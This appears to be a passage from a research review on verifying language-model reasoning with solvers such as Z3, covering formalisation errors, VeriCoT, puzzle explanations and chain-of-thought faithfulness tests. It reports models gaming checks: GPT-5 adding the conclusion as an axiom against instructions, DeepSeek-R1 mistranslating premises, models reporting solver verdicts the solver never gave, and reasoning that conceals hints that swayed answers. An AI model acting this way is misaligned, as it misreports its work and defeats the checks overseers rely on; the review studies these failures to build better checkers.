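Before Z3 can test a step for local support, the step's claim and cited premises must be translated into logical formulas. This translation, or formalisation, was done by hand in the line-by-line comparisons with Z3's proofs. Automatic checkers usually use a language model for it, and Z3 cannot check whether the resulting formula means the same as the sentence.

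### One sentence, two formulas

Take the row 3 5 3 again, where a and c are true when the left and right 3s are unshaded. Suppose an explanation contains the step "Both 3s can't be unshaded, so the left 3 is shaded." The first half of the sentence has two plausible translations (∧ means "and"):

| Reading | Formula | Does "the left 3 is shaded" follow? |
|---|---|---|
| At least one 3 is shaded | ¬a ∨ ¬c | No, because it could be the right one |
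| Each 3 is shaded | ¬a ∧ ¬c | Yes |

The uniqueness rule is ¬a ∨ ¬c, so the step is faulty. If the translator writes ¬a ∧ ¬c, Z3 passes it.

The same mistranslation can make a sound step fail. "Both 3s can't be unshaded and the left one is unshaded, so the right one is shaded" is valid. But if the first clause is translated as ¬a ∧ ¬c, the premises contradict each other, and a checker that requires consistent premises will reject the step.

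A checker could catch this mistranslation by comparing each premise with the puzzle's rule clauses, since ¬a ∧ ¬c isn't one of them. A consistency check alone would miss it, because shading both 3s breaks none of the row's three clauses.

Ambiguity like this is common in ordinary English. In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) give the example "Every student read a book", which may or may not mean that they all read the same one. They cite an audit in which up to 48% of translated sentences had more than one legitimate reading.

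### How VeriCoT checks a step

VeriCoT, which researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Amazon Web Services developed, checks written reasoning about rules, tax law and biomedicine. It handles each step as follows:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula, using the names and relations that earlier steps introduced. If these aren't enough, it adds new ones and tries again, up to three times.
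2. Z3 tests whether the statements accepted so far contradict the formula.
3. If they don't, Z3 tests whether they imply it. If they do, the step passes.
4. Otherwise, a language model proposes further premises from the question, the source document or common sense, and translates them too. The program discards any that contradict the accepted statements. The step passes if the remaining premises and the accepted statements together imply it.

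The program labels a failed step "untranslatable", "contradiction" or "ungrounded". "Ungrounded" means that it found no sufficient premises. The reasoning passes only if every step does. Another language model can then judge whether the added premises are acceptable.

In the paper's main example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. Under the rules in a document, children under 21 who live with a parent qualify for a benefit. One step is the claim that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. This doesn't follow logically from his birth year alone, so the model adds the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. Z3 can then derive the claim.

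*VeriCoT* also says that the program would report a contradiction if the step had claimed "at most 15". That is a mistake, because someone who is at most 15 is also at most 18. With the premise given, the correct label would be "ungrounded". A contradiction would require another premise that sets a minimum age.

Searching for premises exposes hidden assumptions, but it can also let a badly argued step pass. SPRING's validity test would accept "Carol owns the fish, so Bob lives in house 2", and VeriCoT could accept it too, by finding the two clues that place Bob in house 2. Only a test for local support would catch the error. Translating the sentence as a conditional wouldn't help, because the clues that imply the conclusion also imply the conditional.

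The labels also depend on which facts the program has collected. In one printed example, a step correctly concludes that a tiger visits a mouse but adds that no other eating relationships exist. VeriCoT translated the added claim as "the mouse eating the tiger is the only case of eating" and labelled the step "ungrounded". In the problem's text, a rabbit eats a dog, which contradicts the formula, but the program had not collected that fact.

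An "untranslatable" step may contain no error. The paper's example is a remark that there "might be jurisdictional implications", which the logic can't express because it has no way to state a possibility. The model deleted the remark when it revised its reasoning, and the revised version passed.

### Passing and getting the answer right

The researchers tested VeriCoT on reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. They used 400 questions from ProofWriter (a collection of small sets of facts and rules), 340 biomedical questions from BioASQ, and 367 tax-law questions from SARA. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's other figures.

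| Questions | Reasoning that passed | Correct answers overall | Correct when reasoning passed | Correct when reasoning failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | about 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | about 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | about 79% |

The paper calls passing a strong predictor of a correct answer. This is true for ProofWriter, whose sentences are simple and whose rules are explicit. For the other two datasets, only about 86 and 56 responses passed, and the differences are small, so chance could explain them.

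A failed check is weak evidence that the answer is wrong. On the tax-law questions, about five-sixths of the correct answers came with reasoning that failed. Some of that reasoning may have been bad, but the program may also have mistranslated it or missed a premise, and we can't tell which from the final answers.

Most reasoning relied on premises that the program had to find. Without this search, pass rates fell to 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6%. A language model judged 84% to 93% of the added common-sense premises acceptable, but only 77% to 81% necessary.

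When the model revised its reasoning using feedback on why it had failed, pass rates rose by 8 to 15 percentage points, while accuracy changed by less than two points in either direction. The revisions may have improved the reasoning, or they may have removed sentences that the checker couldn't handle, like the remark about jurisdiction. The paper acknowledges that VeriCoT can't guarantee that either the English reasoning or the added premises are correct.

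### Do models mistranslate to get a proof?

A model could get its proof accepted by choosing a translation that makes the proof easier but misstates the English. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) looked for this in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, using 303 logic problems in English, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. The models had to translate each problem's premises into axioms for Lean, a program that checks proofs, and then prove or disprove the conclusion. Lean checks that the proof follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms match the English.

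Kim and colleagues counted a mistranslation as gaming if it let a proof succeed that would have failed with a faithful translation, whether or not the mistranslation was intentional.

When the models translated and proved in one pass, gaming was rare. In some runs, the prompt told them which answer to prove, right or wrong, and in others it also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. They usually reported failure when they couldn't prove the answer they were given. A language model examined 124 wrong answers from these runs and judged the translation faithful in 95. The hint may have had some effect, since 17 of the 49 wrong answers with it had unfaithful translations, compared with 12 of the 75 without it.

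The results were worse when the models translated first and then had to prove the conclusion from that fixed translation. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 attempts, although the prompt prohibited changing them. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues classified, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. DeepSeek-R1 did this only once, but it made mistakes in the translation, which were harder to detect.

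For example, in one problem, a premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. Proving the conclusion requires a rule connecting results in a place to results at the event held there.

- GPT-5 kept the place and the event separate, couldn't connect them, and added the conclusion as an axiom. It then answered "uncertain" anyway.
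- DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its reasoning had noted that this reading would make the theorem trivial.

Comparing the axioms before and after the proof reveals GPT-5's addition. It can't reveal DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation, because the axioms never changed. The language model that judged the translations also missed this error, and there was no sign of it in the proof or in the answer, which was correct.

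The two-stage setup may have encouraged additions, because a model couldn't go back and correct a faulty translation. The study still gives a reason to translate an explanation's premises without showing the translator the conclusion, so that it can't adjust the premises to reach that conclusion.

### Contracts and unstated assumptions

Contracts are harder to translate because much of their meaning depends on unwritten assumptions. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, gave five models clauses from real non-disclosure agreements and asked whether each clause implied a second statement, contradicted it or left it open.

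In one condition, the model answered from the English. In another, it translated both texts into formulas and was supposed to run Z3 to classify them, but gave the verdict itself. In a third, the researchers ran Z3 on the formulas.

| Model | English only | Model's verdict on the formulas | Z3's verdict on the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
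| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

The paper concludes that formal structure improves accuracy. Three of the five models did better with it than with the simple English prompt, and only Claude improved by more than four points. All five did better with it than with a more elaborate English prompt, but every model did worse with that prompt than with the simple one.

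The models' verdicts often didn't come from the formulas. Wang and colleagues call it "scope laundering" when a model reports a verdict as the solver's but the solver returns something else. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen. Excluding invalid formulas lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6%. In 0.7% to 4.4% of cases, Z3 correctly found that a statement followed or was contradicted, but the model missed a constraint in the same formulas.

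The translations also contained assumptions with no basis in the contract. For a clause about returning materials on request, one translation added permissions and obligations that would outlast the agreement. The prompt partly encouraged this by asking the models to write out assumptions from the legal context.

Z3's lower accuracy is due partly to failed code and partly to strict logic. The researchers counted code as wrong if it still failed after three repair attempts, which happened in 23.6% of DeepSeek's cases, 28.7% of Llama's and none of Claude's. People also found the task difficult. Two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels and mostly disagreed about whether a statement followed or needed a further assumption.

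### Fixing the vocabulary in advance

A translator that invents its own names may use two names for one thing, or one name for two things. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026), a paper on translating logic problems, describes the usual precaution, which is to list the objects, choose the variables and their possible values, and only then translate the constraints. In Hitori, the cell variables already serve this purpose. A translator limited to c01_01 to c05_05 can't invent relations the way DeepSeek-R1 did in the study by Kim and colleagues, when it used "adores" to translate a phrase about designs *by* someone called Max.

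However, a fixed vocabulary doesn't settle how the words combine. Both translations of "Both 3s can't be unshaded" use the same two variables.

### Translating back into English

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tests a translation by reversing it. A model turns a sentence into a formula, turns the formula back into English without seeing the original sentence, and translates that English into a second formula. Z3 then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

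They tried this on 227 traffic and wildlife rules from Texas law, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and a fixed vocabulary for each area of law. At first, the two formulas agreed for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area. When the formulas disagreed, the model tried to identify and repair the faulty translation, which raised agreement to between 79% and 86%. When Claude identified the faulty translation and GPT-5.2 did the rest, agreement reached 91% and 95%.

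If the last two translations are perfect, the formulas will agree even when the first translation is wrong, so agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose the model mistranslates the sentence about the 3s as ¬a ∧ ¬c. If it then correctly translates that formula into "both 3s are shaded" and that sentence back into ¬a ∧ ¬c, the check passes. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that a condition missing from both formulas will go unnoticed.

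They also had a small language model compare the original English with the back-translation. It flagged a change in meaning in 9% to 24% of the rules whose formulas agreed, and in 14% to 46% of the others. These judgments are unreliable for individual rules, but showing the back-translation to a person could work well in a puzzle, since anyone who knows Hitori would notice that "both 3s are shaded" isn't the uniqueness rule.

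Clark and Katz found that the round trip did badly with small models. When they made one change to each correct formula, such as reversing an implication, the round trip still accepted 78% of the altered formulas in one collection and 84% in another. Their own method lists a sentence's possible readings with a hand-built English grammar, then uses Z3 to check whether the model's formula is equivalent to one of them. It rejected every altered formula. But when they used it to filter questions for a solver, it approved every sentence in only 26% to 70% of the questions, depending on the collection, and the solver answered all of those correctly.

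The grammar can show that a reading is possible, but not that the writer meant it. In a few cases, it accepted "no A is P" as a translation of "some A is not P", a reading few English speakers would intend. It might therefore accept either formula for the sentence about the 3s.

*SymDiag* (2026) translates each step in two ways and flags the step if the results are incompatible, to avoid mistaking a translation error for a reasoning error. This would catch the ambiguity about the 3s only if the two translations happened to use different readings.

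### Having the model write the formal steps

The model could also write its reasoning in logic from the start, so that nobody has to translate it. Ma and Hu (2025), in *Logically Constrained Decoding*, asked ChatGPT-5 for a resolution proof that four pigeons can't fit into three holes if no two may share one. It wrote 74 sound steps, some useless or repetitive, then wrongly claimed on the 75th that it had reached a contradiction.

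This was a single informal trial with a 2025 model, although Ma and Hu saw similar failures with Claude Sonnet 4. A simple program can check each resolution step, so the false ending is easy to detect. But using formal steps didn't prevent the model from making a reasoning error, which a reader might well miss after 74 correct steps.

Ma and Hu use a program to prevent invalid steps. Before the model writes each piece of text, the program blocks any continuation that can't lead to a legal resolution step. They tested nine small open models on the version with three pigeons and two holes, 50 times each. Every attempt completed the proof with the restriction, and none did without it.

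But much of the success may come from the program. Only finitely many clauses can be derived, so a model that can write only legal steps and can't repeat itself must eventually reach the contradiction, even if it chooses at random. Testing random legal steps would show how much the models contributed. The method also slows down as proofs grow, because the program must track every possible next step. For three holes, Ma and Hu had to add a rule against needlessly long clauses before a small model could finish.

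A resolution proof is also a poor explanation for most readers, who need English beside the formulas. The English and the formulas can then differ in meaning, as they can in SPRING, which also relies on the model's own translations of the clues.

### Why puzzles are an easy case

In Hitori and Sudoku, a program writes the rules as formulas before any model is involved, so there are no unstated assumptions to recover. A checker can reject any premise that isn't a rule, a clue or an established result. A claim about the colour of one cell in a 5×5 Hitori grid has only 50 possible translations, since there are 25 cells and two colours.

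Logic-grid puzzles are somewhat harder because their clues are in English. But each puzzle has only a few clues, so a person can check the translations once and reuse them for every explanation.

The words that connect the claims can still be mistranslated. A translator that recognises the usual argument for r1c4 might read ChatGPT-4o's "allow" as "force" and write "if r1c4 is shaded, both 3s are unshaded". Z3 would then verify a claim that ChatGPT-4o didn't make.

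## Testing whether the stated reasons produced the answer

Even if a model's explanation matches a solver's proof line by line, the model may have guessed the cell and worked out the proof afterwards, which checking the text alone cannot detect.

The Hitori explanations can't show whether the stated reasons produced the answer, because Pacheco and colleagues gave the model both the proof and the conclusion. It is still possible to test how closely the explanations depend on the proof. ChatGPT-4o's explanation for r5c4 used the last two clauses in the opposite order to Z3, so it didn't simply transcribe the proof. Giving the model a different valid proof for the same cell would show whether the explanation changes with it.

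When a model finds the answer itself, researchers usually test causation by changing something and running the model again.

### Planting a hint in the prompt

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts containing cues that favoured one answer, such as a pattern in the position of the right options or a supposed expert's opinion. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026).

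Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025) then tested models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. In a further experiment, reinforcement learning made a model use hints more often, but its written reasoning mentioned them in less than 2% of cases.

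Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, which all pointed to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer, which happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

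These are the same responses on which different classifiers gave different overall rates, and the disagreement is much larger for individual hints:

| What the hint claims | Acknowledged, Claude as judge | Acknowledged, keywords and then a panel of models |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
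| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A leaked answer key contains this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion is the most acknowledged hint by the keyword method but the second least acknowledged by Claude's judgments. The keyword method counts any mention of the professor's opinion, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model can mention the professor, appear to work out the answer independently, and still adopt the professor's choice.

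Young also compared the models' private reasoning with the answers that users see. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the private reasoning mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the visible answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress their acknowledgment of the hint. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select one answer, so the visible text may have contained few reasons of any kind. The gap still matters for puzzles, because players normally read only the visible text.

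Cornish and Rogers ran a hint test on logic puzzles, which Young also describes. They gave 445 puzzles to DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Helpful hints are the harder case for a proof checker, because a model can use a hint to find the right cell and then write a valid proof for that cell, which the checker will accept.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than other models do. But *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that failing to mention a hint doesn't always make the reasoning unfaithful. Suppose a model reads "an expert thinks Bob lives in house 2", looks for a proof, finds one, and answers based on it. The hint influenced the search, but the stated reasons still produced the answer. *Thought Branches*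 (2025) investigates this influence by restarting the model from different points in its reasoning, which can show whether the hint acts early, late, or through a small bias that builds up sentence by sentence.

### Cutting short or corrupting the reasoning

A more direct test changes the reasoning itself. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter assistant and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one experiment, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model answer from the part they kept. If the answer was the same as with the full reasoning, the removed sentences probably hadn't affected it.

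The researchers also replaced one sentence of the model's reasoning with a mistaken version and let the model continue. In one algebra problem, the correct answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. After they changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%, so the reasoning clearly affected its answer.

The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. Logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam had the second-highest rate, although writing out the reasoning raised accuracy on them by only one percentage point. Answers can therefore depend on the reasoning even when it barely improves accuracy.

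On most tasks, larger models depended less on their written reasoning. Models also depended less on it for easier addition problems. If the same is true of puzzles, stated reasons are least likely to affect the answer for simple deductions like the 3 5 3 pattern, which are also the easiest to justify afterwards.

Lanham and colleagues caution that a model that settles on an answer before explaining it may still describe its reasons accurately. An unchanged answer after a planted mistake is also ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the reasoning or noticed the mistake. *RFEval* separates these cases by counting an open correction as faithful and a silent one as unfaithful. In the Hitori explanation for r1c2, the model derives that r2c5 is unshaded, then treats the cell as shaded without comment. This resembles a silent correction, although nobody planted the mistake.

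These tests work only on reasoning that comes before the answer. If a model answers first and explains when asked, the explanation can't have caused the answer, though it may accurately describe what did.

### Models trained on a solver's search

None of these experiments checked the reasoning against a formal reference. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing validity and causation together. They trained small models from scratch to write out a search of a 30×30 maze, then a path through it.

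The training searches came from A*, a standard algorithm that always explores the candidate cell with the lowest sum of path length so far and estimated distance left. The written search, or trace, records when A* adds a cell to its list of candidates and when it explores one. A program can replay a model's trace and reject it if it enters a wall, jumps to a cell that isn't a neighbour, explores a cell that isn't on the list, or leads to a different path from the one the model gives.

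The researchers also trained models on swapped traces, which paired each maze and its correct path with a search of a different maze. The table shows results on new mazes of the kind used in training, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions.

| Training mazes | Training traces | Correct paths | Valid traces among these | Correct paths after reinforcement learning | Valid traces among these |
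|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | None | 10.0% | – | – | – |
| No loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| No loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Cave-like | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| Cave-like | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

The models trained on swapped traces did at least as well as those trained on correct ones. Their traces describe the wrong maze, so they can't be how the models found the path. Writing a trace still helped in some way, since a model trained to write none solved only 10% of the mazes without loops.

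The models trained on swapped traces show only that a model can reach similar accuracy without deriving the path from the search. The models trained on correct traces may still have derived it that way. A valid trace followed by a correct path therefore isn't evidence that the trace produced the path. Testing that would require editing the trace while the model was running, as Lanham and colleagues did with written reasoning.

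In the cave-like mazes, reinforcement learning raised the share of correct paths but made valid traces rarer. The share of all mazes with both a correct path and a valid trace fell from about 46% to 39%, so the additional correct paths don't fully explain the decline in valid traces. In the mazes without loops, the traces stayed valid. Rewarding only the solution can therefore make reasoning less valid, but doesn't always do so.

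One bad step invalidates the whole trace, which may be thousands of symbols long. In a separate test, the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 87.9% at the lengths used in training to 51.8% for the longest searches. Some of that drop may be because longer traces have more steps that could contain an error.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) followed this up with arithmetic word problems in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. A program checks which quantities each step uses against those it needs, so it can detect a right result with a wrong reason. In one problem, each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 of another organ, and each salt marsh has 21 manatees. To count the organs in a manatee, a model should add the 21 glands and the 18 other organs. If it uses the 21 manatees instead of the 21 glands, the total is still correct but the step has used the wrong premise.

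The models were trained only on correct traces. On problems of the longest length used in training, just 0.5% of their correct answers had invalid traces. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% did. More than half of those invalid traces had no mistake in format or arithmetic, and nearly all of these used the wrong inputs somewhere. This was the most common error that a reader who couldn't see the problem would miss.

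Swapped traces were much less successful here than in the mazes, so the maze result doesn't generalise to every task. Models trained on swapped traces solved 81.7% of problems of familiar length, compared with 87.6% for models that wrote no trace. On longer problems, the swapped-trace models solved about 17%, barely more than the 15% they would get by always answering zero. Models trained on correct traces solved 58% to 83% of the longer problems.

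Puduppully and colleagues say they didn't measure causal faithfulness, but one of their experiments shows how changing a problem can reveal behaviour that an ordinary test misses. The models normally computed only the quantities needed to answer the question, which looked like planning. When the researchers kept the text but asked about another quantity, the models more often computed unnecessary ones. Between 89% and 97% of these extra quantities were on the route to the quantity in the original question. Training questions had always asked for the last quantity in a chain of calculations, and the models had apparently learned to work towards it.

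### A proposed test: changing one clue

A researcher could test explanations of puzzle deductions the same way, by changing a clue that the deduction needs and checking whether the answer and the explanation change as they should. No published study appears to have done this with logic-grid or Hitori puzzles, so the test below is a proposal.

The closest study is Nakamura's *Interventional Grounding Audits* (2026), which used 50 problems of the kind "Alex is a wumpus. Every wumpus is a tumpus." Nakamura replaced one category with an invented word throughout the problem, reran GPT-4o, and checked which steps changed. The test detected all 150 cases in which a premise determined the category in a step's conclusion.

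It also found that in 66% of correctly solved problems, some step failed to respond to a premise it should depend on. Every case, however, involved a premise like "Alex is a wumpus". Renaming "wumpus" everywhere leaves the conclusion "Alex is a tumpus" unchanged, so the test can't detect this kind of dependence, as Nakamura acknowledges. Renaming also leaves the logic intact, so a model could respond correctly just by copying the new word. Changing a puzzle clue is a harder test because the model has to reach a different answer.

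The test needs a deduction with exactly one minimal premise set. Otherwise, the model could lose a clue and still have another valid argument for the same answer. A solver can find suitable deductions without listing every set:

1. Remove each clue in turn and test whether the deduction still follows. The clues whose removal breaks it are indispensable, and every minimal premise set contains them.
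2. Test whether the indispensable clues prove the deduction by themselves. If they do, they are the only minimal premise set, because any larger set would contain a clue it doesn't need.
3. Change one of these clues so that the puzzle still has one solution but the cell in question has a different value.
4. As a control, change a clue outside the set in a way that leaves the value alone.
5. Run every version several times in separate conversations, and check each explanation for local support.

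The repetition matters because models vary from run to run. In Nakamura's study, this variation caused 36 of the 39 false alarms, even at the model's least random setting.

Suitable deductions should be easy to find. *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) examined 400 cells from ZebraLogic puzzles that a solver could fill in by simple propagation, and only 6% had a second minimal set of clues.

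The three-house puzzle from the SPRING paper provides an example if one leaves out the clue that Bob drinks tea. Five clues remain:

1. The cat's house is the next one to the right of Alice's.
2. Tea is the drink in house 2.
3. The fish belongs to Carol.
4. Whoever has the dog drinks coffee.
5. Coffee is not Bob's drink.

The question is where Bob lives. Alice doesn't have the cat and Carol has the fish, so Bob has the cat and Alice has the dog. Bob therefore lives immediately to the right of Alice, in house 2 or 3. Alice drinks coffee, so she can't live in house 2, where the drink is tea. She must live in house 1, so Bob lives in house 2. This argument uses the first four clues, which are the only minimal premise set.

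If the second clue becomes "Tea is the drink in house 1", Alice can't live in house 1, so she lives in house 2 and Bob in house 3. Most of the explanation should stay the same, but the step that excludes a house for Alice and everything after it should change. In the control, the last clue becomes "Coffee is not Carol's drink", and Bob stays in house 2.

| Answer after the tea moves | Explanation | What it would suggest |
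|---|---|---|
| House 3 | Uses the new clue correctly | The answer depends on the clue, and the explanation reflects that |
| House 3 | Leaves out the clue about tea or still puts tea in house 2 | The answer depends on a clue that the explanation doesn't report accurately |
| House 2 | Mentions tea in house 1 | The cited clue may not have affected the answer, or the model made a logical mistake |
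| House 2 | Still puts tea in house 2 | The model probably overlooked the change; the explanation may accurately report that misreading |
| House 1 | Anything | The model made some other mistake, so the result says little about causation |

A single result proves little because a model that guesses will choose house 3 a third of the time. It is more useful to measure how much more often the answer changes with the tea clue than with the control.

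One could also use the explanation to choose which clue to change. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (Sia, Belyy and colleagues, 2022) uses an explanation's logic to construct a new case and checks whether the model's prediction fits that logic. In the puzzle, this would mean changing each clue the explanation cites, then each one it omits. An explanation that never cites the clue about the dog has left out a cause if changing that clue changes the model's answer.

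Juran and colleagues tried something like the first half of the test. They trained small models on logic problems, then removed a premise that the answer depended on. The models still answered that the conclusion followed, but they gave only a label, so there was no explanation to compare with the answer.

### Why a passed test is still indirect

A model could solve the three-house puzzle by trying arrangements until one fitted all the clues, and then write the deduction about Alice's coffee. It would still pass the test, because its answer and explanation would both change correctly when a clue is changed. The test can show that the answer depends on a clue, but not which inferences the model used to get from the clue to the answer.

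Having only one minimal premise set doesn't show which steps a model took, because the same clues can support several proofs. In Juran and colleagues' sample, 71% of the cells had no inference that appears in every proof. Yang and colleagues' clue counts have a similar limit, since they describe a claim within its puzzle rather than the model's steps.

Changing a clue can also have side effects. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) acknowledges that an edit may make a model attend to other parts of the input and base its answer on those. The new puzzle may also be harder than the old one, and the model may solve it by a different method.

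If the model writes its reasoning before the answer, one could also edit a step, for example by inserting "Alice lives in house 2" into the reasoning for the original puzzle, and see whether the model then puts Bob in house 3. This tests whether the answer depends on a stated inference as well as on a clue, although the model may correct the mistake.

Experiments on a model's internal activity are more direct. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a model that solved 97.5% of its test Sudokus. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read facts about the board from the model's internal activity, then altered the activity that encoded a fact. If this disrupted a correct prediction, the model had been using that activity.

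The alteration is essential because a model may contain information that it doesn't use. *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* (2024) used another Sudoku model's output scores to recover the digits still possible for a cell. This shows that the model had information a solver would use, but not that its choice of digit depended on that information. These models write moves rather than English explanations, so researchers would still have to connect each internal fact to a sentence.

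### When a valid explanation is enough

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether an explanation led to the answer. A mathematical proof is no weaker if its author first guessed the theorem. Similarly, a player who asks why a Hitori cell must be unshaded wants a valid argument, and one that the model composed after answering is as useful as one that led to its answer.

*The promise and limits of LLMs in constructing proofs and hints* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3 on 1,050 partly finished student proofs from a logic tutor. The model's hints about the next step were accurate 75% of the time. Accuracy was 87.9% at the first level and declined at later ones. For students, the pressing problem is that a quarter of the hints were wrong, and a checker could catch many of these without anyone knowing how the model had produced them.

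Some researchers go further and define faithfulness without reference to the process that produced the answer. *Why Not?* (2026), a paper on explaining mission plans, calls an explanation faithful if every claim in it can be checked against the planning constraints and the solution. An explanation of why a plan leaves something out must cite constraints that together rule it out, and no unnecessary ones. These constraints play the same role as a minimal premise set in a puzzle, and an auditor can check them without trusting whoever wrote the explanation.

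The argument is strongest when the rules allow only one decision. A valid proof that a Hitori cell is unshaded rules out the alternative, so the answer is right even if the model got it from a hidden hint or a lucky guess. The argument is weaker when the rules allow several decisions. Suppose two schedules both satisfy every constraint, and a model chooses one because of a hint in the prompt. The model can truthfully say that its schedule breaks no rule, but the same is true of the other schedule, so the explanation leaves out the reason for the choice.

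A valid explanation is also weak evidence that the model's next answer will be right. A model that solves cells by pattern matching and justifies them afterwards may fail on an unfamiliar grid, even if all its earlier explanations were sound. That risk is acceptable to someone who checks each answer, but relying on unchecked answers requires evidence about how the model reaches them.
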